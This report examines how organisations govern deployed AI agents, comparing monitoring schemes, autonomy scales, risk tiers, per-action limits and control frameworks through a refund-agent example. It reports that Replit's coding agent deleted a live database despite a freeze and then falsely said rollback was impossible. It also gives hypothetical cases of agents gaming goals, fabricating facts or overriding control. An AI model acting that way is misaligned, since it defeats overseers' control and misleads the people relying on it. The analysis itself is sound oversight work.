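Nobody can observe these risks directly, so CENTRY treats each as depending on a hidden state that changes slowly. A fourth hidden state represents the ordinary, rapid changes in an interaction, so that one odd exchange does not look like a lasting problem. At each step, CENTRY does the following:

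1. It compares the latest interaction, yₜ, with its own prediction, and calculates a "surprise" of −log p(yₜ | earlier interactions and interventions). An interaction that seemed unlikely gets a high score.
2. It updates its probability distribution for the hidden states, using all the interactions and its own past interventions.
3. It converts the mean μ and the uncertainty Σ of each slow state into a rating between 0 and 1, written ρʲ = gʲ(μʲ, Σʲ).
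4. It chooses an intervention from the ratings, c = π(ρᴰ, ρᴴ, ρᴹ).

CENTRY also revises its predictive model and the rule π as it goes. Ideally it would choose the rule that minimises the expected value of

w₁S + Σ wʲ max(ρʲ − bʲ, 0) + w₂C

where S is the next surprise, bʲ is the highest acceptable rating for each part, C is the cost of intervening and the w's are weights. The rule must also keep the estimated probability of exceeding each budget below a set limit. Surprise on its own does not count as risk, because an unusual answer can be harmless and a harmful answer can be entirely typical.

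The paper's example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, it replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had given such a confident, unsourced answer a probability of 4%. The surprise is therefore −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, which is above the 2.5 at which CENTRY flags a case for investigation. The data rating is 0.977, above its limit of 0.3, while the hardware and model ratings stay well below theirs. CENTRY therefore blocks a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It forecasts that the data rating will fall to about 0.02.

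Banerjee and Raju ran no experiments. They chose the numbers in the example, including the hidden states and the effect of the intervention, to show how the calculation works, so the example doesn't establish that the assistant's answer was wrong or that blocking the source would help. They prove many theorems, but under strong assumptions that an organisation would have to check for its own system. For instance, one theorem limits the expected time to detect a lasting rise in risk, but it assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the new conditions from the moment they begin, when in practice much of the difficulty is finding out that conditions have changed.

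The division into data, hardware and model also fits agents poorly, because it has no separate component for permissions, outside tools or human oversight, although the paper says that others could add them. If the retailer raised the refund limit to $500, the risk would rise even if the data, hardware and model stayed the same.

Part of the idea could still be useful on its own. The retailer's staff read 100 cases a day. Software could score all 2,000 by how surprising they are and pick out a few dozen more for staff to read. Those extra cases would have to be left out of the count towards the threshold, because two wrong refunds in 300 cases is weaker evidence of a general problem when the cases were selected for looking odd.

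### The costs

Reviewing 100 cases a day at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, or one full-time job. At $25 an hour, that costs about $210 a day, more than the $160 cost of the refund agent's ordinary mistakes. The review is therefore worth paying for mainly because it would detect a jump in the error rate. A retailer that considers such jumps very unlikely could reasonably review fewer cases and take longer to detect one.

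NIST considers monitoring after deployment crucial because AI systems can behave in variable and unpredictable ways. Its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three practitioner workshops and a literature review, and found many obstacles. These include financial costs, a shortage of experts, misaligned incentives, and logs scattered across different systems, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Scattered logs would especially complicate the monitoring of agents, since a single refund may leave records with the model supplier, the order system and the payment company.

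The benefit also depends on how quickly the agent changes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers placing outside evaluators inside leading AI developers, much as each US nuclear plant has at least two resident government inspectors. It concludes that rapid progress probably already justifies continuous assessment at these developers, but that the costs may be hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic reviews give similar assurance. It expects such cases to be uncommon among the leading developers. They are probably more common among deployers, some of whom run a fixed model on one narrow task for months. The paper also warns that evaluators who work alongside a developer for a long time may lose some independence, and suggests that colleagues outside the developer periodically review their findings. A retailer's reviewers could have the same problem if they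 report to the manager who introduced the agent.

Costs grow further when an organisation has many agents. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, propose tracking all of a hospital's agents with a few indicators. At the third of their four maturity levels, at least 95% of agents have a named owner, no more than 5% run without active ownership, and no more than 8% operate outside their approved configuration. They compared their framework with weaker arrangements in 12,000 simulated runs of three invented hospitals, and it reduced incidents by 56–63% relative to no governance. But they had assumed that their framework would detect 78–92% of problems and a generic one only 25–50%, so its advantage largely followed from their assumptions.

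The simulation is more useful as a warning about the effort that controls require. When the introduction of the controls stalled partway, there were 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111. The overhead of central control grew roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.3, so doubling the number of agents multiplied the overhead by about two and a half. These figures also come from assumptions, but it is plausible that an organisation would set up reviews for its first five agents and be unable to keep them going for fifty.

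People also get tired of checks that rarely find anything. At the refund agent's normal error rate, someone who reads 100 cases a day will see a wrong refund about once every ten days, and may well be skimming by then. If the retailer checked every three days, errors would reach the threshold of two in 300 by chance four or five times a year, and each false alarm would require staff to approve every refund. After three such weeks, the head of customer service might start looking for reasons to ignore the next alarm. The retailer could plant a few known mistakes in the sample to test whether reviewers are still reading carefully, and use a second, larger sample to confirm an alarm before making the restriction long-term.

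Perhaps the most serious drawback is the temptation to deploy early. A team that is behind schedule can argue that the last round of tests is unnecessary because the reviewers will catch any problems in the first week. This is sometimes true, but it means that customers run into the problems before the team does, and catching a problem after launch doesn't help if nobody can undo the harm. The retailer can guard against this by setting the standard for launch before anyone discusses monitoring. If the standard is no more than three wrong refunds in 3,000 test cases, an agent that makes nine should wait, however good the reviewers are.

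## The case for matching safeguards to autonomy and authority

An organisation with fifty agents cannot test and watch each one as closely as the retailer watches its refund agent. People who favour matching safeguards to autonomy and authority would concentrate their effort on the agents that have the most access and make the most decisions without approval. An agent that summarises public news for one team might need only a log and an owner, while one that moves money unsupervised might need independent testing, a daily cap and an executive's signature.

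Few people would object to the principle of matching safeguards to an agent's autonomy and authority. It is much harder to measure the two well enough to base safeguards on them, and to keep the measurements accurate as the agent's work changes.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described ten levels of automation for remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At the lowest level a person did the whole job, and at the highest the computer decided whether to do it and whether to tell anyone. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) later defined six levels for cars, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

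Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role:

1. **Operator:** the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a decision on a consequential action.
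5. **Observer:** the user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues apply all five levels of autonomy to one imaginary agent, keeping its model and tools the same. When a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI, the agent at the first level suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at the fifth it delivers a finished report. The researchers conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy regardless of its abilities.

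*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy, modelled on the SAE's levels of driving automation, and attaches a sign-off to most of them. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, and presents the scale as a starting point for discussion.

| Level | What the AI may do | Who should authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inform people, who take every action | Not specified |
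| 1 | Act, with approval for each action | The business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan that a person has approved | A manager and the security team |
| 3 | Act alone within set boundaries and refer everything else to a person | A formal review board |
| 4 | Act across a broad area while people watch for anomalies | Executives, who accept the risk in writing |
| 5 | Set its own goals | Nobody; Reavis considers it unsuitable for companies today |

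Reviews also become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4.

The numbers on different scales don't match. The refund agent is at Level 3 on Reavis's scale but at the fourth level on Feng and colleagues' scale, because staff approve only the larger refunds. A contract that permits "Level 4 agents" could therefore mean agents that ask before doing anything important, or agents that never ask. Level names can mislead too, since in one of the scales compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user.

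Many scales also combine what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) rate the two separately. A reviewer first rates the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could use. The reviewer then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable, or rejects the design if it never is.

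ExxonMobil matched safeguards to autonomy and authority in two systems. One finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts a job to fill them. It could do all this unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because a mistake in the size of equipment is hard to correct once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either system, so the cases show that a large company finds the method usable, but not that it reduces harm.

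### Scoring an agent with TrustX

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published by the Responsible AI Institute in July 2026, includes autonomy as one of twelve dimensions. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each. With the limits from its approval in place, the refund agent might score as follows:

| Dimension | What scores 3 | The refund agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
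| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | Pays up to $200 alone, but staff can step in | 2 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | Decides one case at a time | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | A wrong lookup can lead to a wrong payment | 2 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | Pays refunds | 3 |
| System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems | Uses an outside payment company | 3 |
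| Blast radius | Harm across the enterprise or to the public | Deals with the public | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | Remembers only the open case | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | The retailer can recover some payments | 2 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of agents | Directs no other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or "crown-jewel" data | Reads addresses and order histories | 2 |
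| Aggregation risk | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it | Sees one customer's record at a time | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes | Has two controlled outputs, email and payments | 2 |

The total is 24 and the average is 2. Another assessor might give data sensitivity a 3, since privacy law covers customers' addresses in many countries, and the framework acknowledges that scoring is subjective. That would not change this agent's tier, because a single 3 puts an agent in the high tier.

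Low-tier agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Recommended safeguards for the medium tier include behavioural boundaries, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. The high tier adds third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require board approval. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

The published rule also uses the average score, with a cutoff of 1.5 between low and medium, but the average never changes the tier:

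- If any dimension scores 3, the tier is high, whatever the average.
- If the highest score is 2, the tier is medium, whatever the average.
- If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1, and the scores put the agent in the low tier.

An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s is high risk, even though its average score of 1.17 is lower than the average of 2 for an agent with twelve 2s, which is medium risk. The only other factor that affects the tier is the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale. The fifth level always puts an agent in the high tier, and the third or fourth can raise a borderline agent from low to medium.

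The rubric also doesn't account for the size of a transaction. The refund agent would score 3 for action authority whether its limit was $5 or $50,000, which puts it in the same tier as an agent that trades shares with the company's capital. A $200 limit arguably falls short of "full" authority, but a score of 2 is for creating or modifying content, which doesn't describe paying out money either. In the paper's own example, a typical transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems, although the paper defines such agents by their ability to execute financial or commercial actions. That score puts the agent in the medium tier, when a 3 would have put it in the high tier.

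The argument for the rule is that an average can hide a severe risk. In the paper's example, a typical decision support tool, such as one that advises doctors, scores 3 for data sensitivity and 1 or 2 for everything else. Its simple average is 1.42, so a cutoff of 1.5 would classify it as low risk even though it handles patients' records. Fina's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework* describes a scheme that averages scores for an agent's autonomy, real-world impact, goal-directedness and generality, so low scores on three of these could offset an extreme score on the fourth.

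The drawback is that most useful agents end up in the top tier. Of the seven typical agents that TrustX scores, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is medium risk, because it remembers the session and sees confidential code. TrustX accepts that strict rules may discourage useful products, but argues that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. That is reasonable for one product, but an organisation with thirty high-risk agents still has to decide which to examine first, and all thirty are in the same tier. It could keep the rule and rank the high-risk agents by the most each could lose in a day, which for the refund agent is $60,000 in payments.

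### Crossing autonomy with authority

Reavis suggests choosing safeguards from a grid of autonomy levels and capabilities. For payments, this would mean approval of each transaction at Level 1, limits on batches at Level 2, and limits on amounts and recipients at Level 3. A simpler grid might look like this:

| | Can only read | Can make changes that staff can undo | Can spend money or do things nobody can undo |
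|---|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each action** | Access only to necessary data; a log | A preview of each change; a backup | Evidence shown with each request; planted errors to test approvers; a second approver for large sums |
| **Acts alone within limits** | Review of sampled outputs; blocks on sending data outside | Sampled review; an hourly limit on changes; a rehearsed way to undo them | Caps per action and per day; daily sampled review; a threshold that brings back approval |
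| **Acts alone across a broad area** | Alerts for unusual reading; a cap on running costs | Constant monitoring; an automatic stop; outside testing | Not in ordinary use; only in a sealed test environment |

The agent that reads sales figures overnight belongs at the bottom left. It needs limits on what it can copy out, but it can read without approval. The agent that pays invoices once a clerk approves them is at the top right, and its safeguards mostly concern the clerk. The refund agent is in the middle of the right-hand column. If the retailer also let it negotiate compensation and choose how to pay, it would move to the bottom right, and the retailer would have to narrow its job or not use it.

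These safeguards have to exist in software as well as on paper. Reavis points out that a policy restricting an AI to development systems is meaningless if nothing prevents it from acting on live ones.

The top row can also look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues describe two agents, one that can earn money alone and one that first needs a user's simple approval. They consider the risks similar, although a safety test might count only the first agent as dangerous. If the invoice clerk approves everything, the invoice agent belongs in a lower row, and the organisation should choose safeguards for that row.

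### Earning and losing authority

An agent can move from one cell to another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) treats agents somewhat like employees who earn promotion. An Intern only reads and reports. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out after approval, a Senior acts within limits and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal runs a whole domain. Each promotion requires good performance, security checks, measurable business value, a clean incident record and sign-off by named roles. *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) has since built this model into the alliance's wider governance framework for agents.

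The alliance gives refunds within limits as an example of Senior work, so the retailer's agent would first spend at least two weeks as an Intern and four as a Junior. It would need accuracy above 95% to become a Senior. To become a Principal, it would need another eight weeks, accuracy above 99% and no critical incidents.

These figures are too lenient for the refund agent. After the bad model update described earlier, it made 40 wrong payments a day, at a cost of $3,200, but still got 98% of cases right, so it would pass the test for a Senior. Eight weeks without a critical incident is also weak evidence that an agent has no rare faults, because a fault that occurs on one day in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of appearing in that time. An organisation would do better to base the standard on the cost of errors, and to keep the daily cap however long the agent's record is.

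The evidence can also be misleading. The alliance describes a healthcare IT team that measured its agent's progress partly by how often staff approved its recommendations unchanged, which they did more than 95% of the time. But approval fatigue could produce the same figure. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, warn that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking. They too recommend testing reviewers with planted errors.

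Weber and Taneja award autonomy separately for each skill, so an agent could send routine emails alone while a person still approved its refunds. For each block of outputs W, they calculate the share that needed correction, ρ(W). Promotion requires

ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃) and ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ

where Wₜ is the latest block, Wₜ₋₃ is the block three earlier and τ is the highest acceptable rate. A person must also authorise it. If the organisation has a reliable automatic score for quality, enough of the outputs must pass that as well.

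Taken literally, the first condition would prevent the best agents from being promoted. An agent that never needs correction has a correction rate of zero in both blocks, so neither rate is lower than the other. The obvious fix is to drop the condition once the rate is very low. Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested ways to improve an agent's answers, but did not test whether promotion and demotion work.

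Their design demotes an agent automatically when its correction rate gets too high or its inputs become too unfamiliar. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion takes up some staff time, while a late one lets the harm continue. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar rule for coding agents and makes a useful addition. The organisation reruns old tasks and demotes an agent whose results have worsened, for instance after a model upgrade. This can catch a bad update before it affects live work.

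An agent can also be given more authority because the environment it works in has become safer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an organisation could let its data agent advise at first, then act under supervision once the tools for undoing its work had matured, even if the agent itself hadn't improved.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, oppose building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their main worry is that such an agent could override human control. With less autonomous agents, developers decide which code the agent can use and can block, for example, communication with outsiders.

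"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) examines statements about agents from research, marketing and news, and assesses how autonomy affects values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. It concludes that risks to people increase as users give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset those risks. It gives the example of a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

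In reply to supporters of full autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues argue that even very general AI should remain under some human control. These supporters hope that full autonomy would help people understand intelligence, compensate for human mistakes, or lead to AI that could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The reply is fairly persuasive, because most of these benefits don't obviously require removing people's ability to intervene.

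Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of their fifth level of autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they see two possible exceptions. The material may be so complex that people's interventions make the result worse, or the agent may work in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. The case for the second exception is stronger, because a closed environment limits the harm without relying on the agent's judgement. The claim about complexity needs evidence for each task, and that evidence would be hard to collect if people could not understand the material well enough to judge the result.

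A further reply, from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), is that an agent could resolve some difficult trade-offs by adjusting its objectives within set bounds, which is weaker than full autonomy. But the paper grants that the line between the two may be very fine, that the risk may not be worth taking, and that people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves.

Much of the disagreement depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. In their table of levels, Mitchell and colleagues describe a fully autonomous agent as one whose model creates and executes new code. That would include an ordinary coding agent that writes a script and runs it in a sealed test environment. They also use a narrower definition, in which the agent can run its code beyond "predefined constraints", and this would exclude the coding agent. The narrower definition makes their argument much stronger and gives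 deployers a practical rule that no agent should be able to change its own limits, logs or off-switch. The refund agent pays most refunds without asking anyone, but it isn't fully autonomous in this sense as long as the harness enforces the $200 limit and the agent cannot edit the harness.

### When an agent's scope changes during a task

The level on an approval form describes an agent's work as a whole, but the risk can change from one minute to the next. Suppose an AI office assistant is tidying a supplier's files. It first reads them, then deletes duplicates, and finally emails the supplier to ask for a missing contract. Its level stays the same throughout, even though the deletions change the files and the email can't be taken back.

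The US military faced this problem with drones and other unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of autonomy levels and found them "not particularly helpful" for design. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, said such scales wrongly imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission. It recommended dividing functions between the person and the computer, and letting the division vary with the phase of the mission.

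One remedy is to assign levels to actions instead of agents, as the Singapore company Dayos did with its IT requests. The assistant could then read freely, delete only files that have a backup, and ask before it sends an email. Reavis considers a similar scheme but worries that several levels per agent would make it unwieldy. Reavis also suggests automatically dropping an agent from Level 3 to Level 1 during a security incident.

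Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate a certificate. This rule addresses changes between tasks, but the assistant used no new tool when it started deleting files.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, would recalculate authority while the agent works:

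1. The organisation sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do.
2. The system records the evidence that justifies the agent's current authority, and the conditions under which that evidence applies.
3. When a condition changes, the system rechecks the evidence that depended on it. The agent's authority may then shrink or recover, but never exceeds the ceiling.
4. Every change in authority gets a new version number. Just before each consequential action, a check rejects any permission that carries an old number.

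For example, the refund agent's tests assumed that the order system was up to date. If the system fell several hours behind, the agent might not see that a customer had already received a refund, and could pay twice. Shajari's method could require approval for every refund until the system caught up. It would also reject a payment that the agent had authorised a moment earlier but not yet sent. Nobody would have to edit the policy, and the agent would not have changed.

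Shajari tested the method on a simulated trading system, where it reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed and blocked outdated orders before they reached the broker. The tests covered only trading and do not establish that the method prevents harm in general. The method also responds only to conditions that the system can observe and that somebody has connected to the agent's authority. If nobody had noted that the refund tests relied on up-to-date orders, the delay would not have changed the agent's authority. The check would also let through a $150 payment to a fraudster on an ordinary day, because the payment would carry the current version number.

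## The case for limits on each action and for reversibility

Shajari's method ends with a check just before each consequential action, and some people would put most of the effort there. They doubt that tests can predict what an agent will do in use, or that monitoring will find trouble soon enough. They want ordinary software to check every consequential action before it happens, and they want people to be able to undo as much of the agent's work as possible.

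The attraction is that a limit works even if nobody knows how likely a failure is. Suppose an agent can spend at most C before it has to stop for a person to review its work, and the organisation can recover a share r of whatever went out wrongly. A failure that reaches the limit then costs at most

(1 − r) × C

whatever caused it. The refund agent's daily cap makes C $60,000. If the retailer also stopped payments at $10,000 in any hour, and could recover half the money, such a failure would cost at most $5,000. That would be true of a bad model update, a new type of fraud or something nobody had thought of.

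The formula doesn't cover failures that stay below the limit, such as the 40 wrong payments a day described earlier. The retailer would still need its daily sample to find those.

Specialists seem to value this kind of control. *AI Security Priorities* ranks detailed permission frameworks for agents third in importance and a risk management framework for agents tenth. Formal proofs that a system cannot take certain dangerous actions rank ninth. These rankings come from the same small panel and fragile scoring mentioned earlier.

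### The guidance from six cyber security agencies

Government agencies in five countries have come close to this view. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories, which could affect the refund agent as follows:

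| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | The agent's payment credential also works for paying suppliers |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | The system checks permissions only at start-up, so the agent keeps paying after an administrator withdraws its access |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | The agent closes cases quickly by refunding doubtful claims |
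| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | During an outage the agent makes up a delivery date, and the accounts agent records it as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents handled a wrong refund, and the logs do not show which one approved it |

The guidance tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. It urges caution because existing security tests only partly reflect real conditions and agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Until methods and standards mature, it advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

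The guidance calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight essential even when an agent's actions are limited. It also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this would rule out the refund agent, which reads addresses and pays out money, and would make some of the guidance's other advice, such as human approval for high-impact actions, seem unnecessary. The guidance probably includes that advice because an agent with a harmless task can still have dangerous access. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can also delete security logs because its access covers the whole file system.

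### Seven controls, applied to the refund agent

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, listing it in a register and refusing access to any agent that isn't on the list. For high-impact actions, it recommends credentials that the system issues only when the agent needs them. For example, the retailer's payment system could issue a credential that covers one order and expires after ten minutes, so a thief could do little with it. If the refund agent instead shared a permanent key with the accounts agent, a thief might be able to use the key for months, and the logs would not show which agent had made a payment.

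**Minimum permissions** limit what the agent can do with its identity. Stanford University IT's *Responsible Agentic AI*, the university's rules for its own agents, allows only read access unless an agent needs to make changes. The refund agent needs to read one order and send money back to the card that paid for it. It has no reason to change a customer's card details or its own $200 limit. The payment system, as well as the harness, should enforce these restrictions, so they still apply if someone uses the agent's credential outside the harness. It should also check them at every request, because the permissions an agent should have may change during the day.

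**Approval for listed actions.** According to the guidance, the people who design or run the system should list the actions that need approval, and the agent should have no say in when it needs approval. The retailer could list refunds above $200, second refunds on the same order and refunds to a different card. If staff received 50 requests a day and spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take an hour and 40 minutes a day.

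**Limits on rate and spending.** If a fault makes the agent pay $200 in every case, it pays out about $16,700 an hour. The daily cap would take more than three and a half hours to stop it, while an hourly limit of $10,000 would stop it in 36 minutes. Ordinary refunds average about $1,700 an hour, so the hourly limit leaves plenty of room for busy periods. A limit on the number of refunds per customer would catch one person making many small claims, which barely affect the total.

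In a **trial run**, software works out what an action would do before it happens, and blocks it if the result would break a rule. If the agent tried to refund the $45 kettle twice, the trial run would show $90 of refunds on a $45 order. Trial runs are especially useful for large batches, because the retailer can check the proposed total before any money is sent. If the usual refund is $40, a backlog of 600 claims should come to about $24,000, so a total of $120,000 would look wrong. But a trial run can't verify the facts behind a refund, such as whether the kettle was really cracked.

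Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or reversing what the agent did. Going back to last week's prompt prevents further mistakes but does not recover money already paid out. The retailer could make payments easier to reverse by holding them until the next morning, but customers would have to wait longer. Somebody would still have to notice a mistake before the money leaves, so reversibility depends partly on monitoring.

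Shutting down an agent should also stop its sub-agents. Suppose the refund agent passes approved claims to a sub-agent that makes the payments. If the head of customer service stops only the main agent, the sub-agent may keep working through its queue. The retailer needs a record of which agent gave which permissions to which sub-agent, so that withdrawing the main agent's access also withdraws the access it delegated. The guidance also recommends that delegated permissions expire automatically, which helps if the record is incomplete. After a shutdown, staff need a list of unfinished cases, because some customers will have received emails promising refunds that were never paid.

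### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database while working for Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

The freeze was only an instruction. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. The team also hadn't realised that the app's test and live versions used the same database. After the deletion, the agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data.

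Minimum permissions would have prevented the deletion, because an agent still building an app needs a test database and doesn't need to change the live one. Enforced approval for deletions would probably have prevented it too, and a trial run could have shown that the command would remove every record. A spending limit would not have helped, because deleting data costs nothing, but a cap on the number of records deleted at once might have. A short-lived identity would have made little difference, because the agent was working in a session that Lemkin's team had started.

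Rollback could reverse the damage and seems to have been available all along. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that already covered database changes. Lemkin nearly gave up on the data because his information about recovery came from the agent that had deleted it. An organisation should therefore rehearse recovery and keep instructions for it that don't depend on the agent. The feature restored the whole development environment, so rolling back could also discard good work done since the restore point.

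Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, the platform flags database changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy and waits for approval. A user who removes a whole database by mistake can ask for it back within seven days. These safeguards are much stronger than warnings in capital letters, but a user who approves a flagged change without reading it could still lose data.

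### MI9 and AGENTSAFE

An organisation with many agents needs a common system for applying these controls. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose one that works with agents from different suppliers. The researchers, who worked on model risk at the bank Barclays, give it six components:

1. An index of the agent's autonomy, adaptability and memory determines how closely the system supervises it.
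2. A common log format records goals, plans and messages between agents as well as tool calls.
3. Continuous authorisation reconsiders permissions when the agent's goal changes, and tracks those it has passed to sub-agents.
4. A conformance engine checks that actions happen in the right order, for example that a manager approves a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the request.
5. Drift detection compares the agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour when pursuing the same goal.
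6. Graduated containment responds to problems in four steps. The system watches the agent more closely, blocks new plans, takes away tools or moves the agent to a simulation where its actions have no real effect.

Wang and colleagues' index is a poor guide to the refund agent's risk because it measures how independent and adaptable an agent is and mostly leaves out its authority. The index scores twelve abilities from 0 to 3 and in effect divides the total by 36. The refund agent follows a short routine and keeps no memory between cases, so it might score 8 out of 36, or 0.22. That puts it in the lowest of four tiers, even though it can pay out $60,000 a day. TrustX put the same agent in its highest tier. Wang and colleagues' example of a containment policy does cover financial exposure separately.

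The conformance engine can also check an action either before or after it happens. In the bank transfer example, the 60-second rule protects the money only if the transfer waits for the manager's approval. Wang and colleagues say elsewhere that approval must come before use, so they presumably intend the transfer to wait. They also design the engine to miss an occasional violation rather than halt legitimate work. That is sensible for an $80 refund, but less so for an email that could reveal a customer's address.

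Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios and compared it with two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools:

| | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | LangSmith with Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 58% | 12% | 2% |

The bottom row matters most for anyone who wants to stop harmful actions before they happen. MI9 did far better than the alternatives, but about four in ten attempts still succeeded. The evidence is also weak, because language models wrote the scenarios and logs and judged the results. Only nine scenarios involved an agent gaining privileges it should not have, one of the main risks MI9 is meant to control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live use and against deliberate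 attacks, and that its checks take computing time.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a broader framework with nine components. Before deployment, the organisation lists what the agent can reach, sets enforceable limits and tests them. During use, it monitors the agent, interrupts it when necessary and provides fallbacks. Throughout, it assigns responsibilities, keeps signed records of the agent's actions and uses the evidence to improve the other components.

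The fallbacks are the most useful addition for the refund agent. If the monitoring system detected something suspicious, it could put the agent into a read-only mode, so customers could still ask where their parcels were while staff investigated the payments. Khan and colleagues also describe graduated responses, from slowing the agent's tool calls to shutting it down permanently, so a minor anomaly need not stop all work.

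Khan and colleagues suggest setting measurable targets for interruption, such as halting unauthorised access to a patient's records within 200 milliseconds with at least 99.9% reliability. Such a target is better than a vague promise of a kill switch, but it's difficult to verify. They plan to evaluate agents on 50 to 100 scenarios and report no results yet. Even if an agent were halted successfully in 100 out of 100 trials, the true reliability could still be only 97%. It would take about 3,000 successes in a row to support the 99.9% figure with 95% confidence.

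### The Berkeley profile and its critic

A similar question about timing has led to a dispute over the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026. The profile extends NIST's AI framework to agents. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the profile defines six levels of autonomy and three tiers of oversight. Software monitors routine actions, people review anything unusual or any decision with a lot at stake, and the gravest issues go to committees of senior staff.

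Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critique from March 2026, argues that the profile's checkpoints come too late. These trigger human review after, for example, a set period without supervision or a set number of calls to other software. An agent can search, retrieve data, delegate work and revise its output in one continuous run, so it may make the important decisions before reaching such a threshold. The critique favors requiring approval before specified actions. It also recommends trial runs, spending limits and a way to reverse changes after a shutdown.

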